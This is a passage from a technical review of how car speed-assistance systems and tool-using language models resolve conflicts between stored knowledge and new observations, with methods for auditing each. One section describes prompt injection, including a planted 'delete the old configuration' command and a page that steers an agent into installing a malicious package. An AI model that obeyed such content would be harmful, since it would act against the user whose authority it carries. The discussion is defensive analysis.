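Whether the percentile correction helps depends on how often documents are wrong. The published scores correspond to an even mix of wrong documents and wrong memories. Without the correction, GPT-4o followed about 61% of the wrong documents and kept about 4% of its wrong memories. With it, GPT-4o followed about 21% of the wrong documents and kept about 17% of its wrong memories. By these figures, the correction reduces errors only if the document is the wrong source in more than about a quarter of such conflicts. A good search engine may well be more reliable than that, in which case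 GPT-4o would do better without the correction. Wu and colleagues note that their dataset contains more errors than a normal one. The method also needs token probabilities, which some providers don't release.

Confidence signals may also carry too little information. In Wang and Vemuri's experiment, the 7-billion-parameter agent was right on 48.1% of the papers. It would have reached 65.6% if it had always picked the correct answer when one was available. The best selection method, which used signals such as the prediction tool's stated confidence, reached 53.7%.

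### Decoding and internal directions

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, changed the probabilities themselves. Their method, context-aware decoding, compares what the model would write with the document and without it, and amplifies the difference. A word's new score is

(probability with the document)^(1 + α) / (probability without it)^α

where α sets the strength, and the software rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model remembers version 2 of a software library, and a registry page lists version 4. Without the page, the model gives version 2 a probability of 0.8 and version 4 a probability of 0.2. With the page, the figures are 0.55 and 0.45, so the model still answers 2. With α at 1, the scores are 0.55² / 0.8 = 0.38 and 0.45² / 0.2 = 1.01. After rescaling, version 4 has 73% and wins.

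On summaries, where the document is the right source to follow, the method raised LLaMA's factuality scores by 14.3%. It would favor a false document just as strongly, because nothing in the formula depends on whether the document is right. In effect, it is an observation-first rule with adjustable strength.

Another approach is to change the model's internal state. At each step, this state is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space assigns a single number to each state. According to *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024), models that are good at following an instruction to use either the context or their memory represent the two choices as distinct values along one direction. Models that are bad at the task lack this separation. If a developer can find the direction, changing the value along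 it could switch the model between sources without a new prompt. This could enforce a precedence rule, but someone still has to decide which source to trust in a given case.

Yang and colleagues looked for a direction in the internal states of three open models that carries some information about correctness. They recorded these states after the code tool returned correct or altered results. Simple classifiers could distinguish the two cases almost perfectly, even though the models often adopted the altered numbers. The researchers then added the average difference between the two kinds of state to the internal states while the models generated answers. This generally led the models to adopt fewer false numbers, but only Qwen3-30B clearly became more accurate. At the strongest setting, all three models became less accurate even when the tool was correct.

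### Prompting and fine-tuning

The cheapest remedy is to change the instructions. Yang and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt on six models. The figures are averages.

| Addition to the prompt | Right answers when search is correct | False search answers adopted | False code results adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 40.2% |
| Compare the result with your own knowledge | 90.9% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
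| Check conflicts with further tool calls | 94.2% | 70.0% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts and explain the answer | 93.3% | 72.0% | 38.6% |

Further checking looks like the best choice because it doesn't reduce accuracy when search is correct, but the models still adopted 70% of the false search answers. Direct information about reliability did little more. When a search result was labeled with a reliability of 0.10 and the prompt told the models to consider that rating, they adopted 71.5% of the false answers. Proper fusion would give such a source almost no weight.

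MemToC's prompts had larger effects and larger side effects. Instructing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to work out which source was more likely to be correct raised the share of its own correct answers that it kept by 32 points. But Llama also followed correct tools 9 points less often and abstained after tool errors 54 points less often. The instruction presumably led it to answer from memory when the tool failed, which would be unreliable because its own answers were right on only about 30% of the questions. Another prompt, which let Llama withhold an answer and flag the conflict, cut its use of correct tool results from 88% to 24%.

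Varlamov and colleagues also trained the four instruction-tuned models on conflicts, half with a correct tool result and half with a wrong one. They used supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model good answers to imitate, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows it pairs of answers with the better one marked. A method counted as successful if it made a model keep significantly more of its correct answers without a detectable drop in following a correct tool.

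| Model | Kept a correct answer: before / supervised / DPO | Followed a correct tool: before / supervised / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.1 / 31.6 / 22.3% | 93.1 / 92.8 / 92.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 / 26.9 / 18.6% | 86.3 / 91.8 / 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 / 3.3 / 6.3% | 91.8 / 97.7 / 91.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.9 / 53.4 / 16.4% | 86.0 / 57.9 / 81.5% |

Both methods succeeded on Llama and Gemma and failed on Qwen and Mistral, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. The figures before and after training cover slightly different questions, but the pattern is clear. Supervised training made Mistral rely less on tools in general, as the right-hand column of the table shows, so its 53.4% is not the best result, though it looks like it. Even the successful models abandoned about 70% or more of their correct answers.

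Nearly every remedy also made the models worse at admitting that they had no answer. The rate of abstaining after a tool error fell in all 12 combinations of prompt and model, and in seven of the eight combinations of training method and model. A developer who measured only resistance to wrong results would have counted most of these combinations as improvements. Yang and colleagues' own training experiments with search tools produced similarly small gains. DPO reduced the adoption of false answers in all three models they tested, but by at most 4.7 points.

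### Guidance that asks for judgement

In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to use judgement about tool results rather than ranking them above or below memory. For example, Claude is meant to trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and to be more sceptical of content from unreliable websites. A fixed ranking would treat these two inputs the same way, because both arrive as tool results.

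But such guidance relies on an ability that is weak in current tests. When Yang and colleagues labelled false search results as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X, and told six models to consider the label, the models adopted the results at nearly the same rate for every source, from 71.1% for X to 72.4% for Wikipedia. None of the six was a Claude model, and a model trained on Anthropic's guidance may do better.

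The Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave, ranks sources of instructions by authority. Text in a tool's output has no authority by default, so the model should treat any command there as information. Anthropic gives Claude the same advice about instructions in documents and search results. This protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or file that an agent will read.

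The rule about commands doesn't settle whether the facts in the same output are true. Suppose a page lists version 4 as the latest version of a library and also contains the line "delete the old configuration". An agent can accept the version number as evidence and ignore the command. If it ranked tool output last for every purpose, it would lose the version number too. Making a model rely more on its context, for instance through context-aware decoding, may also make it more likely to obey commands there, a risk that Sun and colleagues point out.

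An attacker may not need to give an agent any instructions. If a user has asked the agent to install the official successor to a library, a web page only has to name a malicious package as that successor, and the agent then installs it on the user's authority. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check claims from unverified sources against their own knowledge, but adds that nobody has tested how well this works against an attacker. Such checks would help little with a package released after the model's training ended, because the model would have no stored knowledge of it.

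## How each scheme can be audited

A system that settles a conflict usually outputs one value and drops the other, so its output doesn't show that the sources disagreed. An auditor has to recover the dropped value and find out which of the two was right.

### Testing a fixed rule

Fixed rules are the easiest to check, because an engineer can read them and test every case. Suppose a car ranks three sources of speed limits, and each can report one of 14 legal limits or nothing. There are then 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 combinations. A program can compare the car's output with the written rule for all of them in seconds.

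Writing out a full table of cases mostly finds ones that nobody thought about. The table would need a row for the choice between dashboard and offline map, which FrogPilot's release notes don't specify. It would also need rows for a missing value, an illegal value such as 15 mph in Britain, and two readings with the same timestamp.

Rules that depend on earlier values are harder to test. The older Mazda display drops a sign's limit after a certain distance, so its output depends on what the car passed before. Testing every combination of inputs at two successive moments takes about 11 million runs, which is manageable, but three successive moments take 38 billion, so testers have to pick a sample of sequences.

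Such a test checks only that the software follows the rule. A camera-first car can pass all 3,375 cases even if its camera misreads every tenth sign. To find out whether the camera should take precedence, testers need to know how often it is right in real conflicts.

Testers only have to look up the true limit where the sources differ. In the earlier example with 1% false readings, the map and camera disagreed on 1,470 of 100,000 stretches, so about 6,800 stretches would yield 100 conflicts. If the camera is right in 32 of these, the 95% interval for how often it is right in a conflict runs from about 23% to 41%. The whole interval is below 50%, so the map should win, at least if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Testers should also check a random sample of places where the sources agree, because the map and the camera may share an error.

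### What the log needs to hold

Counting conflicts requires a log of both values from before the software chose between them. The entry below is invented.

| Field | Example | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value, its date and the data version | 50, surveyed March 2024, map release 2026.2 | Whether the map was stale |
| Observed value, time of observation, time of arrival, confidence | 30, 14:03:07, 14:03:08, 93% | Whether the reading was late or overconfident |
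| Position and the map entry the car looked up | 4 m from the motorway, entry for the service road | Whether the car used the wrong road's limit |
| Adopted value and the rule or weight behind it | 30, camera first | Whether the software followed its specification |
| Software version | 8.1.4 | Which release made the choice |
| Later evidence | Twelve other cars read 30 here | Which source was right |

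An audit needs more than the fused value, which no longer shows whether the sources disagreed. Disagreement can be the only sign of a partly faulty sensor, which Schumann and colleagues consider more dangerous than a dead one because complete failure is trivial to detect. Partial faults can arise when a mechanic calibrates a sensor wrongly, vibration slowly turns it, or a busy computer delivers its data late.

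A log of disagreements can help find such faults. If one car's camera disagrees with the map three times as often as the same model of camera in other cars, the camera is probably at fault. If every car disagrees with the map at the same spot, the map is probably out of date, although a damaged sign would produce the same pattern.

European law limits what such a log may contain. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) bars speed-assistance systems from continuously recording, keeping or transmitting data about particular incidents of speeding, beyond what they need to work or what other vehicle-approval laws require. A record of the two speed limits and which one prevailed doesn't need to include the car's speed, so it seems compatible with this rule. A record of how the driver reacted would be more doubtful.

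The regulation requires carmakers to report how much of the time or distance drivers had the system switched on, and how often they kept to the displayed limit or overrode it. Approval authorities had to pass combined figures to the Commission for two years from July 2024. These figures may show that drivers distrust a system, but not whether the map or the camera supplied the limit they ignored.

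An agent's log can hold its saved notes, the raw output of each tool and its final answer. The log should keep the raw output rather than the model's summary of it, because the summary may obscure a conflict. To get the model's answer from memory, an auditor has to rerun the agent with the tool switched off.

### Injecting conflicts and scoring each case separately

Real conflicts are rare. At Lambert and Hays's rate of about one map change per 540 km of city driving, a test car would have to drive about 54,000 km to encounter 100 changes. Conflict injection is faster, and it lets testers produce all four combinations of right and wrong sources.

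Auditors need a separate score for each combination of right and wrong sources. In an invented test of 1,000 speed limits, system A always follows the camera, while system B weighs its sources, sometimes badly. When both sources are wrong, the right output is "unknown".

| Case | Number of tests | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| Only the camera right | 50 | 50 | 40 |
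| Only the map right | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 990 (99.0%) | 987 (98.7%) |

A has a slightly better total, although it never uses its map in a conflict. The total is a fair guide if real roads have the same mix of cases, because A would then make fewer errors, but the mix can change. If a low sun raises the number of cases in which only the map is right from 8 to 80, and both are right in 868 cases, A scores 91.8% and B scores 96.9%. A carmaker with the four separate scores can work out the total for any mix.

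To audit some rules, testers have to create a conflict. For a newest-first rule, they should deliver an old reading late, as happened with the car that spent two weeks in an underground garage. For a lowest-value rule, they should lower the value from one source at a time, restore it, and measure how long the low value lasts. For a voting rule, they should introduce the same error into two sources at once. For a system that calls for human help, they should send hundreds of requests within a few minutes, because Waymo's confirmation checks worked in small power cuts but caused a backlog in a large one.

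The weakness of injection is that testers choose the errors, and they tend to pick obvious ones, which are easier to catch. When Wu and colleagues reversed the risk scores of stocks, a comparison with stored scores caught every case, but it caught none when they shifted the scores by one step.

### The European approval test

European approval of speed assistance already includes a small test of conflicts between map and sign, though the regulation doesn't call it that. Testers put up signs that differ from the usual ones, or temporarily alter existing ones, and the car's map must not contain the test signs. The stated aim is for cars to recognise temporary signs, such as those at roadworks. When the test is on a public road, the map therefore holds the ordinary limit while the sign shows a different one, and the sign is always right.

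This covers only one of the four cases, and a strict map-first car will fail it. None of the sign tests includes a false or irrelevant sign paired with a correct map entry.

False readings can count against a car only in the road test. The pass marks are 90% of the distance overall and 80% on each type of road. The test covers 400 km, with at least a quarter on each of urban roads, other ordinary roads and motorways, and at least 15% in the dark. Testers may stop after 300 km if the score has stayed within 5% over the last 50 km. The carmaker, the test laboratory and the approval authority agree on the route beforehand.

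Several conditions make the road test easier. The requirement doesn't apply to damaged or covered signs, or in blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow, when a camera most needs a map. A limit also counts as correct if it matches either the legal limit or the response that the regulation's catalogue lists for that sign, even when the two differ.

If a car uses a map, inspectors must be able to check the version of its data easily. The yearly map updates are free for only seven years, but the car must meet the road test's accuracy requirement for at least 14. If 1% of limits fall each year, a map last updated in year seven will be wrong on about 7% of stretches by year 14, which would use up most of the 10% margin for a car that relies on its map. Under the regulation, periodic inspections cover the failure warning light and, where the car's electronics allow it, the software's integrity and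 functioning, but they don't include another 400 km drive.

Auditors can count the question marks shown beside assumed limits as a visible form of abstention. However, a car has to show the question mark only when the system has no limit of its own. If the car's map and camera disagree, it can display either limit without a question mark.

### Counting changes of limit instead of kilometres

In tests published in June 2026, Thatcham Research scored three cars both by distance and at each change of speed limit. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, calls the second method "event-based". Auto Express names the cars and adds the figures for the Tesla.

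| Car | Right over the distance | Right at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

An invented route shows how the same drive can produce both numbers. Over 100 km, the speed limit changes 40 times. The car gets 10 of the changes wrong, and each time it shows the wrong limit for an average of 870 metres, until it reads another sign or its map gives the correct limit. It is wrong for 8.7 km in total, so it scores 91.3% by distance but only 75% by event.

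In the real tests, the MG had the wrong speed limit over 8.7% of the distance and at 25.7% of the changes in limit. If each error began at a change, the MG's wrong limits lasted about a third as long as an average limit, and the BMW's lasted about a sixth as long.

Scoring by distance hides conflicts because most of the distance lies between speed limit changes, where the map and the camera usually agree or the car keeps the value it has. Every scheme gets these stretches right. The sources differ most often at a change, where the map has to switch at the right place and the camera has to read a new sign, so that is where the choice of rule matters.

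According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, Thatcham ignored response delays of up to two seconds, and the errors included speed limit changes that a car missed altogether. Autocar also reports that the three systems represent about 10% of those in new cars, so other cars may do better or worse.

Scoring by event ignores the size of an error, so a display of 60 in a 50 zone counts the same as a display of 100. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance told Auto Express that the Tesla, when wrong, was usually 10 mph out, while the BMW was much further out. The BMW made the fewest errors, but they were larger than the Tesla's. Counting only real changes in the limit also misses false signs that a car detects between them, such as the 30 sign on a parallel road.

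Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) closes part of this gap by scoring both measures and counting any change in the displayed limit as an event. If a car suddenly shows 30 on a motorway, that counts as an event the car got wrong. The displayed limit must change no more than two seconds before or after the real one does. The test route is at least 2,000 km long and crosses three to five countries.

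The protocol gives carmakers some leeway. The event score covers only the kinds of speed limit that a maker claims its system can handle. The distance score covers all of them, but it still depends mostly on roads where limits change less often, because at least 60% of the route in each country is motorway and only 5 to 10% is urban.

The pass mark for events may also have become easier. The draft of Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024) required more than 80% on both measures. The July 2026 version keeps that threshold for distance but lists "> 80 -10%" for events, which probably means a tolerance of ten percentage points. On Thatcham's figures, the MG would fail at 80% and pass at 70%.

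The European Commission could add an event score to its own test without a longer drive. If the limit changes every 2.5 km, a 400 km route has 160 changes. A score of 90% would then have a margin of error of about 5 points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish the MG from the BMW.

### Checking the map on its own

A carmaker that uses a map must also show that the map's speed limits are reliable enough across the EU. Van der Laan and colleagues wrote a map-testing guideline for the Traveller Information Services Association (TISA), an industry body. They warn that without a common method, two assessors could reach different results for the same map, and that assessors who know little about maps could test them unfairly.

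For example, a road might have 10 changes of speed limit and 40 signs that repeat the current limit. If the map is right at every repeated sign but at only 7 of the changes, an assessor who counts all 50 signs scores it at 94%, and one who counts only the changes scores it at 70%. TISA's guideline counts repeated limits as one.

The guideline also uses precision and recall, two standard measures of detection. Suppose a map lists 100 changes of limit, of which 90 are real, and the road has 120. Its precision is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and its recall is 90 out of 120, or 75%. Low precision means the map lists changes that don't exist, and low recall means it omits real ones, so the two figures show which kind of error to fix.

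TISA's members include map providers, and the guideline recommends a method but doesn't require one, partly because providers compete on how they assess quality. Testing the map alone also doesn't show what the car does when the camera disagrees with the map, and a car with an excellent map can still follow every misread sign.

Comparing two suppliers' maps is an easy extra check, but it is becoming less informative. Van der Laan and colleagues describe EU rules, in force since January 2025, that require providers of traffic information services to use the speed limits that public authorities publish, once these data reach a minimum quality. This should make maps more accurate, but two suppliers may then repeat the same authority's mistake.

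### Checking the weights in a fused system

A fused system may have no rule to read, but auditors can compare its stated confidences with results. To draw a calibration curve, they group the system's claims by stated confidence and plot the share of each group that was true. A group of 100 claims made at 90% confidence has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, so it can expose a system that is right only 75% of the time but not one that is right 87% of the time.

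Auditors should draw a separate calibration curve for conflicts. Suppose a car's software uses a false-reading rate of 0.1% for its camera, but the true rate is 1%. When the camera reads a speed limit of 30 and the map lists 50, the car assigns 83% confidence to 30, which is correct only 32% of the time. Such conflicts arise on fewer than 1.5% of stretches of road, so the car's average confidence over the whole drive is too high by less than one percentage point, and a single curve for all stretches would look almost perfect.

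A calibrated system can still be unhelpful. If a car is right about the speed limit 98% of the time and attaches 98% confidence to every limit, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never helps a driver recognise a doubtful limit. Auditors therefore also have to check that the stated confidence falls when the sun is low or the map is old.

A Kalman filter produces variances instead of probabilities, which engineers can check with the chi-squared statistic from its surprise test. If the variances are right, the statistic averages 1, and its average over 100 independent readings should fall between about 0.74 and 1.30 in 95% of cases. If the real errors are twice as large as the variances imply, it averages 4. An average well below 1 means that the variances are too large and the filter gives good readings too little weight.

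The audit has to include the readings that the filter rejected. Suppose the real errors are twice the stated ones, and the log keeps only the readings that passed the 95% gate. Because the gate removed the largest disagreements, the average squared disagreement of the rest, divided by the variance the filter predicts, is about 1.1. That is close to the expected value of 1, so the filter looks healthy.

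Rare changes can also be hard to detect from the overall average. In the earlier lane-line example, the statistic averages 6 for a line that a crew has moved by half a metre. If 0.5% of lines have moved, the overall average rises only from 1 to 1.025, which wouldn't be clearly distinguishable from chance even with 10,000 readings. Counting consecutive rejections at each place would find such lines much sooner.

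The test uses only the disagreement between the sources, so testers don't need to know the true position. However, the filter passes if the map and the sensor are wrong in the same direction. If testers have a precise reference position, they can run the same calculation on the filter's actual errors.

### Swapping in a false map or memory

A learned system may have neither a rule nor usable variances, so auditors have to find out how it uses a source by changing that source. They can run it on the same camera recording three times, with the correct map, with no map and with a false one. Suppose a network finds 95% of pedestrian crossings with the correct map, 70% with no map and 25% with a map from which testers have deleted the crossings. Compared with having no map, the correct map raised the detection rate by 25 percentage points and the false one lowered it by 45.

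These figures can also be used to estimate how stale a map can be before it does more harm than good. If a share p of the crossings is missing from the map, the network gains 25 × (1 − p) points and loses 45 × p, so the map is worth having as long as p is below about 36%. The estimate is crude because it assumes that a wrong entry affects only its own crossing.

The result depends on how realistic the false map is, because a network can learn to recognise an edited map, as Lambert and Hays's map-only detectors did. A real outdated map, like Nuro's from 2020, is better. The run without a map can also be misleading, because a network that always had a map in training may do badly without one for that reason alone. A network trained without maps gives a fairer comparison.

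Whichever map they use, auditors should score the changed elements separately, because the unchanged ones dominate an overall score, as they did in ArgoTweak.

Testers can change an agent's saved notes, for example by writing port 8080 in the notes and 9090 in the configuration file, and watch whether the agent opens the file before it connects. Facts in a model's weights are harder to change, so testers can instead sort questions by whether the model answers them correctly without tools, as MemToC does, and vary the tool result.

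### Rewording the test and repeating it

A language model's score can depend on details unrelated to the conflict, such as the wording of MemToC's instructions. A score from a single wording may reflect the prompt as much as the model, so an audit should use several wordings and report the range of scores.

The kind of tool failure also matters. Varlamov and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B abstained after 89% of "service unavailable" errors but after only 43% of timeouts and of refused permissions. Testing only "service unavailable" errors would have made the model seem much more careful than it was.

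The way the model calls the tool can also distort the results. In another of their tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the tool's result in 99% of episodes when the software made it call a particular tool, but in 33% when it could choose freely. The drop came from badly formed calls, not distrust of the tool, and forcing the model to write valid calls restored the 99%. Auditors should test a model through the same interface that its users will have.

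Automatic grading should itself be checked. In an earlier version of MemToC, human readers found 11 answers that mentioned the conflict. A program that searched for telltale phrases found two of them. A language model found about three quarters, but most of the answers it flagged did not mention a conflict. People still have to read a sample of the answers to see whether they mention a conflict.

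Any of these results can be out of date after the next update. New map data change how often the map is stale, and retraining or a new prompt can change how a model uses its tools. Even if the software stays the same, a better camera can make a map-first rule the wrong choice.

Testers should compare results before and after an update case by case, because totals can stay the same when individual changes cancel out. Llama abstained 88% of the time after both timeouts and "service unavailable" errors, but 84 of its 542 responses fell into a different category depending on the error. Similarly, a new release of a car's software could score the same as the old one while making new errors on streets where the old release was right.

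Auditors should keep some test conflicts unchanged, so that releases remain comparable, and add new ones each time. If developers see only the same cases, they may tune the system to them, and the score will rise without general improvement.

### Rules for driver assistance and automated driving

Recent UN rules for vehicles rely less on fixed pass marks than the European speed-assistance test does. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible. Approval combines an audit of the maker's documents, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring of the cars in use. The regulation also defines an identification number for the software relevant to approval. A software number doesn't by itself identify the map data, so an auditor also needs the map version.

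The regulation distinguishes what a system "shall" do from what it "shall aim to" do, which may not always be achievable. According to Van der Laan and colleagues, the system shall aim to determine the speed limit for its lane, and it shall continuously display the limit it has determined. One wrong limit is therefore not a breach, but a missing display would be. The system also may not assist above the country's highest speed limit. In a country with a maximum of 130 km/h, this rule filters out a misread 180, but not a misread 90 in a town.

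In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted a regulation for self-driving cars, listed as number 185 by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks such rules. According to the forum's session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies more on the maker's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough.

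UN News (2026) adds that makers must have audited safety management for the whole life of the system, keep monitoring and reporting how the cars perform, and show that their test environments, including simulations, are credible. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's reading of the March draft of a parallel global regulation, finds no numerical performance requirements and no required technology. So a maker can choose any scheme for settling conflicts between map and sensors, as long as it can argue that the car is safe. An auditor could reasonably ask for the four separate scores as part of that argument.

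Self-driving cars must also carry a data store. UN guidance on the store lists time-stamped events, such as switching the system on or falling back to a safe state, and a more detailed record around triggers such as collisions, including the car's movements and sensor information (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). An April proposal would require images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after a trigger (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

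These records are useful after a crash but may not explain it. Images of the Phoenix pole would have shown the pole, but not its low damage score or the missing road edge in Waymo's map. The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash because Uber's software had recorded each classification and predicted path. The published summary of the guidance doesn't mention the map's value or version, or conflicts that cause no collision, so carmakers would have to log these voluntarily. None of these rules apply to software agents, so their developers have to decide what to test and record.

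### Audit table

The table pairs each scheme with its most typical failure. Many systems combine schemes and need several rows.

| Scheme | Typical failure | Test that exposes it | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge wins | Follows an outdated entry and ignores correct observations | Change the sign or the tool result and leave the store as it is | Date and version of the entry, and the rejected observation |
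| Live observation wins | Adopts a misread sign or a false tool result | Supply a false observation beside a correct store, and a query that fails | Raw observation, its confidence, and the stored value it replaced |
| Newest input wins | An old value that arrives late replaces the current one | Deliver an old reading late, and retract a value after the system has stored it | Time of observation, time of arrival, and the replaced value |
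| Lowest value wins | One falsely low source holds the value down | Lower one source at a time, restore it, and time the recovery | Which source set the value, and for how long |
| Votes and calls for help | Sources share an error, or too many requests arrive at once | Put the same error in two sources, and send hundreds of requests together | Origin of each value, and waiting times |
| Fusion with stated weights | Wrong variances or confidences let a bad source override a good one | Calibration curve for conflicts only, and the chi-squared average over all readings | Variances, confidences, and rejected readings |
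| Learned fusion | Copies the old map where the road has changed | Swap in a real outdated map and no map, and score changed elements separately | Map version, network version, and output with and without the map |
| Language model with tools | Repeats a false result without a warning | Correct, false and failed tool results for questions with known answers, in several wordings | Answer without tools, raw tool output, and versions of the model and prompt |
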